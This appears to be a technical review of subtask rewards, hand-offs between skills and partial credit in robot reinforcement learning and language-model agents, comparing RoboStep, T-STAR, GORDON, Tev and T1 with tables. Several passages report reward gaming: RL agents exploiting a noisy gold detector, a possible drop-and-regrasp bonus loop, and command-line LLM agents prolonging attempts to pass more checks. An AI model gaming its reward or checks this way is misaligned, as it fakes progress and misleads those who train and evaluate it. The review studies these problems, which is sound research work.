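Zhang and colleagues then compared RoboStep with other rewards on 50 Meta-World, 19 ManiSkill and six SoftGym tasks. Five of the other rewards came from models that estimate overall progress from images, including Robometer and the RoboReward model from Lee and colleagues. Every policy was trained from scratch, with the same learning algorithm and policy inputs for each reward.

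| Reward | Meta-World | ManiSkill | SoftGym | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 7.5% | 3.2% | 37.2% | 8.8% |
| A bonus per subtask only | 16.5% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 11.8% |
| Robometer | 5.5% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| TOPReward | 5.1% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| LRM-Progress | 6.3% | 1.8% | 22.8% | 6.5% |
| RoboReward | 9.1% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| SOLE-R1 | 16.3% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
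| RoboStep, visual checks | 53.5% | 40.3% | 38.3% | 49.0% |
| RoboStep, rule-based checks | 68.3% | 42.6% | 31.2% | 58.8% |
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 81.8% | 31.0% | 57.7% | 67.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models work better as checkers of finished subtasks than as predictors of overall progress. The table does not establish this, because RoboStep's local rewards use information that the progress models lack. For example, RoboStep reads the positions of a peg and a hole from the simulator when it rewards an arm for bringing the peg closer to the hole, whereas a progress model has to judge the distance from images.

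In the second row, a bonus for each subtask divides up the task but gives no guidance between bonuses, and the success rate was only 11.8%. Adding the local rewards and rule-based switching raised it to 58.8%. Most of RoboStep's advantage over the progress models may therefore come from accurate guidance within subtasks, whichever model checks for completion.

RoboStep had other advantages over the progress models. If a policy succeeded in fewer than half of its validation attempts, GPT-5.5 received the training diagnostics and revised the reward, for up to five rounds. Zhang and colleagues adjusted only settings for the progress models, such as how often to query them. They state that GPT-5.5 did not use the benchmarks' success signals to write the rewards, but the published rewards for six ManiSkill tasks include such a signal.

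The way Zhang and colleagues used the progress models may also have hurt the models' performance. RoboReward, Robometer and LRM-Progress scored the attempt every ten steps, and the policy received the latest score again at each step in between. This resembles giving the score as a reward at every step, the form of reward most prone to stalls. In their own robot tests, Lee and colleagues had used RoboReward only at the end of each episode.

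A fairer test would give both kinds of model the same information. For example, an image-based model could supply the guidance within each subtask while the checker triggered each switch. Without such a test, the comparison shows that RoboStep's whole system works much better in simulation, but it doesn't show whether a vision-language model is more useful for checking completion than for scoring progress.

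The results also depend on the kind of task. Visual checks did better than rules on SoftGym, where a simple rule may not capture whether a cloth is properly folded, but a reward for final success alone did nearly as well as visual checks. The tasks most like inserting a table leg are those that need precise placement, such as inserting a peg. On these, RoboStep reached only 16.5% with visual checks and 28.3% with rules.

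### When the completion check is wrong

A switching reward depends on checking subtasks correctly, and agents can learn to exploit mistakes in the checks. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), agents dug for gold with a detector that sometimes misjudged whether a square contained any. Some learned to dig in the same square repeatedly until the detector wrongly reported gold. Agents were much less vulnerable when the method took into account that repeated readings of one square are related. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats the reward machine's state as hidden, so the agent must estimate it, whereas RoboStep stores a single index with no measure of uncertainty.

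Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of errors by replacing the vision-language model with an artificial checker that made mistakes at fixed rates. On three Meta-World tasks, policies succeeded in 94.0% of attempts when the checker was always right. Success fell to 66.0% when the checker rejected 30% of completed subtasks, and to 21.8% when it accepted 30% of unfinished ones.

A false rejection does little harm, because the same reward stays active and the checker can try again. At a 30% error rate, the chance of three wrong rejections in a row is less than 3% if the errors are independent. But repeated checks make false acceptances more likely. Even at a 5% error rate, ten checks of an unfinished subtask have a 40% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. The agent then receives a bonus it has not earned, and the reward switches to a subtask the agent is not ready for.

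Real models made far more mistakes than this. Zhang and colleagues tested five of them on 200 completed and 200 unfinished examples from each of two tasks, then trained one policy for each combination of model and task.

| Model | Sweeping: unfinished examples accepted | Sweeping: policy success | Lever: unfinished examples accepted | Lever: policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.5% | 0% | 81.5% | 4% |
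| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.0% | 44% | 55.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5% | 26% | 83.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.5% | 58% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0% | 0% | 61.5% | 0% |

The error rate did not reliably predict how well the policy learned. On sweeping, the model with the most false acceptances produced the best policy. On the lever task, the model with the fewest false acceptances produced a policy that never succeeded. Each result comes from one training run, so chance may explain some of this.

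Qwen3.5-9B, which accepted about 80% of the unfinished examples, was also the checker used for the 49.0% average on 75 tasks. The system could work with such a poor checker because it usually consulted the model only after the simulator's measurements had indicated completion for one or more steps in a row, which screened out most unfinished subtasks.

Success was much lower when Zhang and colleagues removed this screening and queried the model at fixed intervals. On the ten Meta-World tasks from the switching test, the success rate was 12.7% with checks every 16 steps, 23.6% with checks every 64 and 31.4% with checks every 128, compared with 92.2% with rule-based checks. The best results at fixed intervals were 43.7% on ManiSkill, compared with 62.0% with rules, and 28.6% on SoftGym, compared with 49.1%. The fixed-interval figures are a better guide to performance when no simulator is available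 to time the checks.

### Moving the index back

RoboStep's index normally moves only forward. If the arm drops the leg after the checker has accepted the grasp, the insertion reward stays active and the policy still receives the index for inserting. An insertion reward that gives some credit for a firm grip may lead the arm to pick up the leg again, but the index is wrong until it does.

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy on four ManiSkill tasks, using policies they had trained without such accidents. In 50 attempts per task, they moved the object out of the gripper or shifted the target after the robot had completed an earlier subtask. Every three steps, the vision-language model compared the current image with one from before the accident and could move the index back.

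The policies recovered in 152 of 200 attempts when the model could move the subtask index back, compared with 3 of 200 when the index could not move back. They recovered in 153 when the simulator supplied the correct index. The model moved the index back within ten steps in 199 attempts and chose the right subtask in 165. The policies could already grasp or push the object again, but did so only when the index matched the situation.

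This is strong evidence that the policies relied on the index. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the model moves the index back when nothing has gone wrong. They also used the correction only after training. If an agent trained with it, the agent could earn the same bonus repeatedly by dropping the object and picking it up again, unless the reward function subtracted the bonus after each drop or gave it only once per episode.

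### Longer tasks and real robots

Zhang and colleagues also used rule-based checks to train policies to move one object to a series of targets without resetting the scene. Each move had three subtasks, and the policies completed ten moves in a row, or 30 subtasks, in 94.1% of attempts. A version without switching, bonuses or the index always succeeded with one move but never with two. Since this version lacked all three features, the result does not show which of them mattered.

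Ten moves also repeat the same skill ten times, unlike furniture assembly. When Zhang and colleagues combined different skills, success on three-part tasks fell to 73.3%, from 99.2% for three identical moves. The different skills were picking and placing, pushing an object, and moving the gripper through a series of points.

In the real-robot tests, a physical arm ran policies trained in simulated reconstructions of four scenes, without further training. The vision-language model periodically checked the images to update the index. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials per task.

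| Task | With the index | Without the index |
|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop | 10 | 8 |
| Put a pen in a cup | 4 | 0 |
| Put a cube in a cup | 7 | 5 |
| Put a Rubik's cube near a cup | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 30 of 120 (25.0%) | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |

The index helped on every task, but a gap of ten successes in 120 trials could be luck. In the reconstructed scenes, where each policy had 100 trials per task, the average success rate was 36.8% with the index and 25.3% without it, which makes a real benefit more likely. All the training took place in simulation, and RoboStep's local rewards use object positions from the simulator. Training with the reward on hardware would require another source for those positions.

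## What is lost when each subtask is rewarded on its own

An agent can neglect later steps even when its reward measures success on every subtask accurately. For example, a robot arm might be able to pick up a table leg in two ways. A low grip, near the threaded end, is secure, but the fingers get in the way during insertion. A high grip slips more often but leaves the threaded end free.

| Grip | Leg lifted | Leg inserted, once lifted | Both steps |
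|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| High | 85% | 90% | 76.5% |

A policy rewarded only for lifting the leg will learn the low grip, which halves the success rate for the two steps together. The arm still attempts the insertion, so it has not strictly stalled, but it again completes an early step and leaves the task unfinished. Some of Popov and colleagues' agents similarly learned grasps unsuitable for stacking.

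The problem arises because the grasping policy never receives the insertion reward. If a single policy earned g for lifting the leg and b for inserting it, the high grip would be better, ignoring discounting, when

0.85(g + 0.9b) > 0.95(g + 0.4b)

This simplifies to b > 0.26g, so even a small insertion reward would be enough. But a low discount factor has almost the same effect as separate policies. If the insertion reward arrives 50 steps after the lift, b must exceed 0.43g when γ is 0.99, and about 18,000g when γ is 0.8, the value Zhang and colleagues used for inserting a peg with RoboStep.

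Foong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HANDFUL*, found an even larger gap between grasps. They trained a simulated four-fingered hand to grasp a block and then do something else while holding it. Their nine grasping policies, which used different fingers and hand positions, grasped the block 94.67% of the time on average. But when the hand had to pick up a second object, success ranged from 0% to 77.8% depending on the grasp. They therefore trained a policy for the second step from each of the nine grasps, dropped the weaker grasps in two rounds and kept the one that led to the most success.

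They also trained one policy on the whole task, with a reward that switched from the first step to the second at a fixed time. It succeeded in 32% of attempts to push a second object, 10% of attempts to press a button and none on the other three tasks. Separate policies, each starting from a well-chosen grasp, succeeded in 62% to 79% of attempts. Dividing the task was still worthwhile, though the comparison would have been fairer if the single policy's reward had switched only after a successful grasp.

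### Two standards for a divided task

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two meanings of "best" for a divided task. A set of policies is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies for any smaller subtasks it uses. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other set of policies that follows the same division earns more reward on the whole task. In the table-leg example, the low grip is recursively optimal and the high grip is hierarchically optimal. Neither standard guarantees the best possible behaviour, because the division may rule that out.

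In Dietterich's example, a robot must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move earns a reward of −1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot is four moves from the upper door and two from the lower. An exit policy rewarded only for its own moves takes the lower door, and the whole trip takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves. Going through the upper door would have taken 4 + 2 = 6. Giving the exit policy an extra reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one corrects the choice, because its total reward then includes the rest of the trip.

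MAXQ, Dietterich's method, keeps track of this remaining value with a *completion function*, written C:

value of choosing a subtask = V + C

V is the expected reward during the subtask, and C is the expected reward from then until the larger task ends. In another of his examples, a taxi receives a penalty of 2 while collecting a passenger. Delivery then brings penalties of 8 and a reward of 20, so V is −2, C is 12 and the total is 10. But C affects only the policy that chooses between subtasks. The policy inside a subtask still does not account for what comes afterwards unless its own reward includes the value of each possible ending.

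Recursive optimality is practical because a policy that ignores what comes next can be reused wherever its subtask occurs. The taxi, for example, uses the same driving skill to reach the passenger and the destination. Such a policy also loses nothing if its subtask can end in only one state. This is rare in robotics, where a gripper can hold a leg at many heights and angles that all count as lifted.

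Researchers have long known how to account for later steps in principle. An algorithm by Thomas Dean and Shieh-Hong Lin, which Dietterich describes, guesses the value of each way a subtask could end, solves the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It reaches hierarchical optimality but can take as long as solving the undivided task. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) reduces the computation by passing the values of possible endings from the larger task down to the subtask. The description of each ending needs to include only details that the subtask can change and that matter later. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same principle, setting the reward for leaving a subtask to the larger task's value at that point.

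### Making one skill fit the next

One remedy is to keep the first skill unchanged and train the next skill from the states the first one produces. In the table-leg example, the insertion policy would practise with low grips. It would have to succeed in about 81% of those attempts to match the overall success rate with the high grip. That may be impossible if the fingers block the hole.

Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, used this remedy to train a simulated arm to reach, grasp and lift a cube. They ran each finished skill 500 times, saved the simulator's state at every success and started the next skill from those states. In a separate navigation test, an agent with two skills, walking to a square and crossing a doorway, reached the goal in 55.5% of attempts on unseen four-room layouts. A single policy given the same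 door positions reached it in 2.0%. However, the researchers wrote the two-skill agent's route through each layout. Its walking skill also ended on a specified square, which made a bad hand-off unlikely, so the test is better evidence for the value of dividing the task than for this remedy.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, instead changed where each skill ends. They argue that a skill trained to start from more varied states will also end in more varied states, so each skill in a long chain must handle a wider range of starting states than the one before. Their method, T-STAR, trains a discriminator for each hand-off between skills. The discriminator learns to output 1 for states from which the next skill succeeded and 0 for states in which the current skill ended. A skill that completes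 its subtask receives this output as a bonus.

Suppose the arm has lifted the leg with each grip equally often. Low grips then make up 50% of the endings but only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%, of the states from which insertion succeeded. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.31/(0.31 + 0.50) = 0.38 for a low grip and 0.69/(0.69 + 0.50) = 0.58 for a high one. The bonus favours the high grip by a factor of only 1.5, although insertion is 2.25 times as likely to succeed from it. The bonus therefore changes the arm's choice only if its weight is at least 0.76 times the reward for lifting.

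Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR in simulation on a table and a chair, each with four parts to attach. They compared it with policy sequencing, which only trains each skill to work from the states where the previous skill ends. Each attached part counts as 0.25 in the average progress score.

| Method | Table, success | Table, progress | Chair, success | Chair, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sequencing | 59% | 0.63 | 0% | 0.77 |
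| T-STAR | 87% | 0.90 | 56% | 0.89 |

The chair is the clearer evidence, because policy sequencing learned to attach three parts but not the fourth. (If both figures describe the same episodes, the success rate cannot be exactly 0%, since average progress of 0.77 requires at least 8% of them to succeed.) On the table, the figures imply that failed episodes under policy sequencing attached only about 0.4 legs on average, so most of them must have failed on the first leg, before any hand-off.

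T-STAR's problem was also easier than the one with two grips. Each subtask ran from picking up a part to attaching it, so the policy that chose the grip also had to attach the part with it. The arm then returned to its starting pose, but a skill could still make the next one harder, mainly by knocking loose parts out of place.

*SkillWeave* (2026) also adjusts the end of each skill, steering the robot towards states in which demonstrations of the next skill began. It measures closeness from the pose of the wrist, arm and hand, so it may miss differences in how an object sits between the fingers. *Refinery* (2025) argues that adapting skills to one another is brittle and resource-intensive in assembly with tight tolerances, and improves each skill separately. This is reasonable when every subtask ends with two parts fully joined, because the end state then barely varies, but it is riskier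 when a subtask ends with a part still in the gripper.

### Rewarding a grasp for the insertion that follows

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models*, put the chance of later success directly into the reward. When a policy completes its subtask, it earns

1 × (predicted probability that the next subtask succeeds)

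If the predictions are accurate, the expected reward is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for the low grip and 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 for the high grip. These are the rates at which both steps succeed, so the policy learns the high grip, and there is no weight to tune.

Liu and colleagues trained the subtasks in reverse order. In their simulated task, an arm grasps a wrench, fits it onto a nut with less than 2 mm of clearance and turns the nut by at least 60 degrees. They trained the turning policy first. They then collected 2,560 successful insertions by a cloned policy, tried five times to turn the nut from each and trained a network to predict the success rate from camera images. They included that prediction in the insertion policy's reward, then repeated the procedure for grasping. For each subtask, they used reinforcement learning to train only a small correction to the cloned policy's movements.

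The table compares this reward with a constant reward of 1 for completing each subtask. To test the skills separately, Liu and colleagues started each one from states that an expert controller had produced. The fifth column is the product of the three separate success rates. It estimates how often the robot would complete the full task if it finished each subtask in a state as good for starting the next as the expert's.

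| Training | Grasp | Insert | Turn | Expected | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 87.1% | 45.7% | 93.4% | 37.2% | 41.4% |
| Constant subtask reward | 98.4% | 92.2% | 99.2% | 90.0% | 54.5% |
| Reward with predicted success | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 87.3% | 85.6% |

The constant reward improved every skill on its own, but the success rate on the full task was 35 percentage points lower than the skills' individual success rates would predict. The cloned policies had no such gap, so reinforcement learning on separate subtasks seems to have created the hand-off problem. Including the next step's chance of success in the reward removed nearly all of it.

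The grasp scores support this explanation. The prediction network gave the cloned policy's grasps an average score of 0.64. Training with the constant reward lowered the score to 0.32, while training with the prediction raised it to 0.73. The last policy learned to maximize this score, so the score alone would be weak evidence. But with this policy the arm also completed both grasping and insertion in 87.3% of attempts, up from 55.5% with the constant reward.

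This is the most direct evidence that separate subtask rewards can cause neglect of later steps, though it comes from one simulated task. Labelling each hand-off took 12,800 trial runs from saved simulator states, which would be impractical on a physical robot. The reward also depends only on success in the next subtask. Suppose that after one grasp, insertion succeeds 90% of the time and turning then succeeds 30% of the time, while after a second grasp the rates are 80% and 90%. The first grasp would earn the higher reward, even though both steps succeed only 27% of the time after it, compared with 72% after the second. Liu and colleagues suggest running all the remaining subtasks when such effects matter.

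### What GORDON shows about hand-offs

Liu and colleagues knew the subtasks in advance, whereas *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) finds them from jumps in a learned reward. GORDON represents each video frame by the objects in it and the distances between them, leaving out the robot. The reward is higher the closer a frame is to the finished task, by a learned measure. In a demonstration, it jumps when something important changes, such as a shoe landing in a box. GORDON cuts the demonstrations at these jumps, then trains a separate reward and policy for each segment.

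Each policy trains from slightly altered versions of the states the previous segment produces. When the robot runs the full task, a motion planner moves the arm to the next policy's starting position without touching the objects.

Protopapa and colleagues tested four long tasks in simulation, with five training runs per method.

| Reward | Item into drawer | Shoes into box | Shoes out of box | Emptying a container | Average |
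|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, undivided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written, one per subtask | 62.5% | 68.7% | 41.2% | 23.8% | 49.0% |
| GORDON | 95.0% | 81.5% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 74.4% |

Because the reward was undivided, the arm learned to open the drawer in every trial but never put the item inside, the kind of neglect described at the start of this section.

The shoe-box task allows the same check as the wrench task. GORDON's three policies succeeded separately in 98.8%, 98.8% and 95.0% of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of 92.7% for the full task. The actual rate was 81.5%, about 11 points lower. The gap was 35 points for Liu and colleagues' constant reward, but the tasks differ too much to attribute GORDON's smaller gap to its design, because a wrench has to stay on the nut during turning, whereas a shoe stays in the box when the arm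 moves away.

GORDON's lead over the hand-written subtask rewards is not evidence of better hand-offs either. On the task of taking shoes out of the box, the hand-written reward has a 60% success rate on the first subtask, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which would result from three training runs that always succeed and two that always fail. GORDON's 80% is likewise consistent with one run in five always failing. Much of the difference on this task therefore arose before the first hand-off.

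Protopapa and colleagues did not test GORDON without the altered starting states or the motion planner, so how much each contributes is unknown. Neither would solve the problem with the two grips. A planner can carry a leg to the hole but cannot change how the gripper holds the leg. The reward also leaves out the robot, so it could score both grips equally if the leg is in the same place.

GORDON mostly avoids this problem by where it divides the task. Instead of making grasping a shoe a separate subtask, it has one policy pick up the shoe and place it, so that policy loses reward if its grasp prevents placement. Dividing a task at points where the gripper is empty and the objects are at rest gives each policy fewer ways to hinder the next. This isn't possible when the robot must keep hold of something, as in Foong and colleagues' tasks. In their real-robot tests, 41 of 75 trials failed,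 and in 27 of those the hand completed the second step but lost the block it was supposed to hold.

### When the division itself is wrong

Better hand-offs cannot fully make up for a missing subtask. Suppose the list of subtasks for a table leg omits turning the leg upright. The grasping policy has finished once it lifts the leg, and the insertion policy may never have practised with a leg held sideways. Liu and colleagues' reward could help by scoring upright grasps higher, but only if the grasping policy sometimes produces them. GORDON might also miss a step such as tightening a screw, because it finds subtask boundaries from changes in objects' positions.

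A completion test can leave out a requirement in the same way. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied simulated household robots that had learned their skills from demonstrations, in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. Most skills succeeded in 77% to 100% of short tests from clean starting states, but robots that chained them completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps. If every skill succeeded 90% of the time wherever it started, a robot would on average complete about 54% of a 12-step plan before its first failure, so ordinary accumulated errors probably do not explain the whole loss.

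One cause was that a robot could count as having reached an object that was visible but too far away to grasp. Rui and colleagues tightened the test by requiring the object to be within arm's reach. This exposed 12 more failures, prompted 25 more attempts to move closer, and allowed the robot to complete its plan for turning on a radio. Most failed attempts still came from poor movement control, so stricter tests alone were not enough. These robots also learned by imitation, so hand-offs can fail even without a faulty subtask reward.

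A badly chosen completion test can trap an agent in a loop. In Dietterich's two rooms, suppose the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves through either door. From most positions, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, whose policy sends it straight out again. The robot never reaches the goal, even though each policy is optimal for its own subtask. Counting only the goal as success in the second room fixes the problem.

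Some tasks have no fixed order. Four table legs can be attached in 24 orders, and a reward that accepts only one of them penalises 23 good solutions. RoboLongR's reordered videos can also penalise valid alternatives. A reward machine could accept every order with 16 states, one for each combination of attached legs. But hand-offs are harder when the order varies, because the best way to end a subtask depends on which one comes next. T-STAR, GORDON and Liu and colleagues' method all assume a known sequence.

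*Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) describes a system that avoids training for each pair of subtasks. A language model directs a fixed robot policy and remembers several ways of doing each subtask. It picks the one that suits the rest of the plan, and before each subtask it checks the scene and corrects anything the previous subtask disturbed. The system completed 63.5% of attempts at long simulated household tasks. Removing either the choice based on later steps or the check between subtasks lowered success to below 40%. BATON does not learn from a subtask reward, so these results support planning for hand-offs but not any particular way of rewarding them.

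Finally, a robot may have to redo a subtask. If the wrench slips off while the arm is turning it, and the sequence can only move forward, the turning policy is left with a job it never learned. Rui and colleagues' system can send the robot back to an earlier skill, and RoboStep's policies recovered from most accidents once the subtask index could move back. A poor hand-off also does less harm when the robot can retry. With the low grip, an arm that can start again after each failure completes both steps within three tries 76% of the time, about the same as a single try with the high grip. Retrying works only if a failed insertion leaves the leg within reach and the parts undamaged.

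## Partial credit for language-model agents

Language models that carry out long computer tasks also tend to fail partway. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of several models on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites. In 42% to 49% of the failures, the agent got stuck midway and repeated actions that made no progress. Models trained only to copy demonstrations got stuck too, so a badly chosen reward cannot fully explain the problem, though the usual pass-or-fail reward does little to correct it.

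### What eight failures teach

*GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used way of training language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others:

A = (R − mean)/(standard deviation + ε)

R is the attempt's reward, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As before, a positive advantage makes an attempt's actions more likely.

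If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from them. When the model passes with probability p, this happens in (1 − p)⁸ of groups, which is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, regardless of how many steps it completed.

Partial credit separates the failures. In the table, each failed attempt earns a quarter of its progress score.

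| Attempts | Pass-or-fail reward | Advantage | Progress score | Partial credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.013 | −1.28 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.065 | −0.63 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.173 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 1.38 |

The last column would be the same if the attempts earned a hundredth of their scores instead of a quarter, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the rewards. So when every attempt fails, even a small amount of partial credit determines the whole update. This helps if the score measures real progress and does harm otherwise.

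### Tev: progress towards a known answer

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,170 computer tasks whose intermediate results a program can check exactly. For each task, a program generates the correct final state, such as a retailer's complete sales database. It then damages the input files in known ways, and the agent has to rebuild that state from them.

A dependency graph lists the required results and which other results each one depends on. In the sales database, for example, the links between tables depend on the customer, product and sales tables. The program scores each result from 0 to 1, then caps that score at the lowest score among all the results it depends on. The progress score Φ is the weighted sum of these capped scores.

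Suppose the customer and product tables have a weight of 0.3, the sales table 0.3 and the links 0.4. The first are complete, the sales table is half right, and the links on their own would score 0.8. The links get only 0.5, because they depend on the sales table, so

Φ = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

An agent therefore can't earn much by producing a plausible final report from bad data. Φ also falls if the agent overwrites a correct table.

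The reward for a whole attempt is

R = 1 (if it passes) + λΦ(final state)

with λ set to 0.25. A separate program decides whether the attempt passes, and Φ is 1 whenever it does. Every pass therefore earns 1 + λ = 1.25, and a failure earns at most λ = 0.25. No amount of partial progress can lift a failure above a pass.

During training, the agent receives partial credit after each turn as the change in Φ. This resembles potential-based shaping, but Hu and colleagues keep the final potential so that failed attempts can earn different totals.

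### Why attempts can still gather at one subtask

The reward ranks single attempts correctly, but training compares policies by their average reward. Suppose one policy always stops at Φ = 0.9 and earns 0.225. Another risks that progress to try to finish, succeeding with probability p and earning nothing when it fails. The second policy averages 1.25p, so it earns more only if p is above 0.18. Hu and colleagues prove that the reward can favour the less successful of two policies only when their pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Rewarding only the change in progress would distort the comparison much more, because the second policy would then earn more only if p were above 0.9.

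The dependency graph can also give many attempts the same score. Work on a later result earns nothing until the results it depends on improve, so scores cluster at a few levels. If all eight attempts end at the same level, their advantages are zero, as they are under a pass-or-fail reward when every attempt passes or every attempt fails. If most attempts reach one level and very few go further, the theory of mediocre outputs suggests that training may stay at that level for a long time, even though finishing the task earns more.

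Hu and colleagues looked for these levels in 12 versions of the sales-database task. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B and a copy they had trained each attempted every version eight times. All 192 attempts received a pass score of zero, so a pass-or-fail reward would have taught the model nothing. Progress scores varied within each of the 24 groups of eight attempts, with attempts ending at about 0.05, 0.26, 0.69, 0.78, 0.90 and 1.

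This shows that partial credit can rank failures that otherwise look identical, but not that the ranking leads to success, because the trained model also failed all 96 attempts. In one group of eight attempts, five reached the limit on text length, two submitted an incomplete database, and one built the whole database but never submitted it. Submitting would have raised that last attempt's reward from 0.25 to 1.25, so the reward did not cause the failure to submit.

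### Did Tev's agents finish more tasks?

The main test used 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, with five attempts at each. After training, the 27-billion-parameter model fully solved the task in 16% of attempts, up from 12%. It solved five tasks at least once, up from three. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved five.

All the extra full solutions came from mathematics and science tasks. On coding and systems tasks, the average partial score rose from 0.74 to 0.82, but the share of attempts fully solved stayed at 20%. On machine-learning tasks, the average partial score rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but the model still fully solved none.

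The results on Terminal-Bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents work through a command line, were somewhat better. The success rate rose from 4% to 10% on selected tasks from version 4.0 and from 9% to 14% on version 3.0, though it fell from 17% to 15% on version 3.0's software tasks. A larger model trained the same way improved from 29% to 37% on the version 4.0 tasks. The share it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%, so training had made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

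These figures compare trained models with untrained ones. To isolate the effect of the reward, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same tasks with different rewards.

| Reward | Average score | Attempts fully solved | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% | 1 of 18 | – |
| Final success only | 0.25 | 6% | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
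| Final success plus Φ at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Final success plus change in Φ | 0.29 | 7% | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

Training with the reward for final success cost more per step because it discarded groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and had to generate others. Partial credit raised the average score at little more than half the cost. The evidence that it helped the model finish is much weaker, since the difference was one task and about one attempt in 90.

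The result in the third row is the closest to stalling. When Hu and colleagues gave the agent the score itself as a reward at every turn, attempts grew longer and more of them reached the length limit before submitting. They attribute this to the agent being rewarded repeatedly for being in a high-scoring state. That version also gave earlier turns no credit for later progress, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition.

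### T1: a reward for every check passed

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used a simpler form of partial credit for command-line tasks. (This is a different group from the one behind the stage-transition reward.) Each task comes with several automatic checks, and the reward at the end of an attempt is

r = P/20

where P is the number of checks passed. They chose the count over the percentage because their harder tasks have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1.

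T1 gives no extra reward for passing every check. The last check adds 0.05, the same as the first, so a complete solution to a four-check task earns 0.2, while passing half the checks in a 20-check task earns 0.5. If an agent has passed nine of ten checks and would lose everything by failing at the tenth, trying raises its expected reward only if its probability of success, p, is above 0.9. With Tev's reward and a score of 0.9, the threshold is 0.18. The risk of losing earlier progress is probably smaller in practice, because a command-line agent can often save a copy of its files before the attempt.

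Yang and colleagues trained a model with 122 billion parameters, using one attempt per task. Their baseline was a second network's prediction of the final reward, based on the attempt so far, rather than a group average. The advantage measured how much better the attempt did than predicted.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.8% | 20.0% | 18.9 |
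| After copying successful attempts | 49.4% | 28.3% | 23.6 |
| T1, after reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 38.0% | 27.9 |

The first two columns give the share of tasks solved, and the third gives an average score that includes partial credit. The 64.0% may slightly overstate performance, because it comes from the best of the checkpoints that Yang and colleagues evaluated on that benchmark during training.

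Reinforcement learning clearly helped, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of partial credit. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 47.2%, but it also used different tasks and started with a less trained model and an untrained prediction network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a matched comparison.

Partial credit alone was not sufficient, either. With GRPO and the same reward, the model solved 51.7% of tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps, and its training reward did not trend upward. T1 had reached 56.2% by step 10. GRPO makes several attempts at each task, so it covers fewer tasks per step. It also gets no training signal from a task when all attempts pass the same number of checks, which may be common because the median task has only four checks. Two evaluations early in training are weak evidence of how GRPO would have performed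 with more training.

Agents given partial credit might collect easy checks instead of finishing the task. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues saw agents prolong their attempts to pass more checks. In the main run, the average number of turns doubled from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. The average reward stopped rising after about 50 steps while success on the benchmark kept improving, which suggests that the agent was not simply accumulating more checks.

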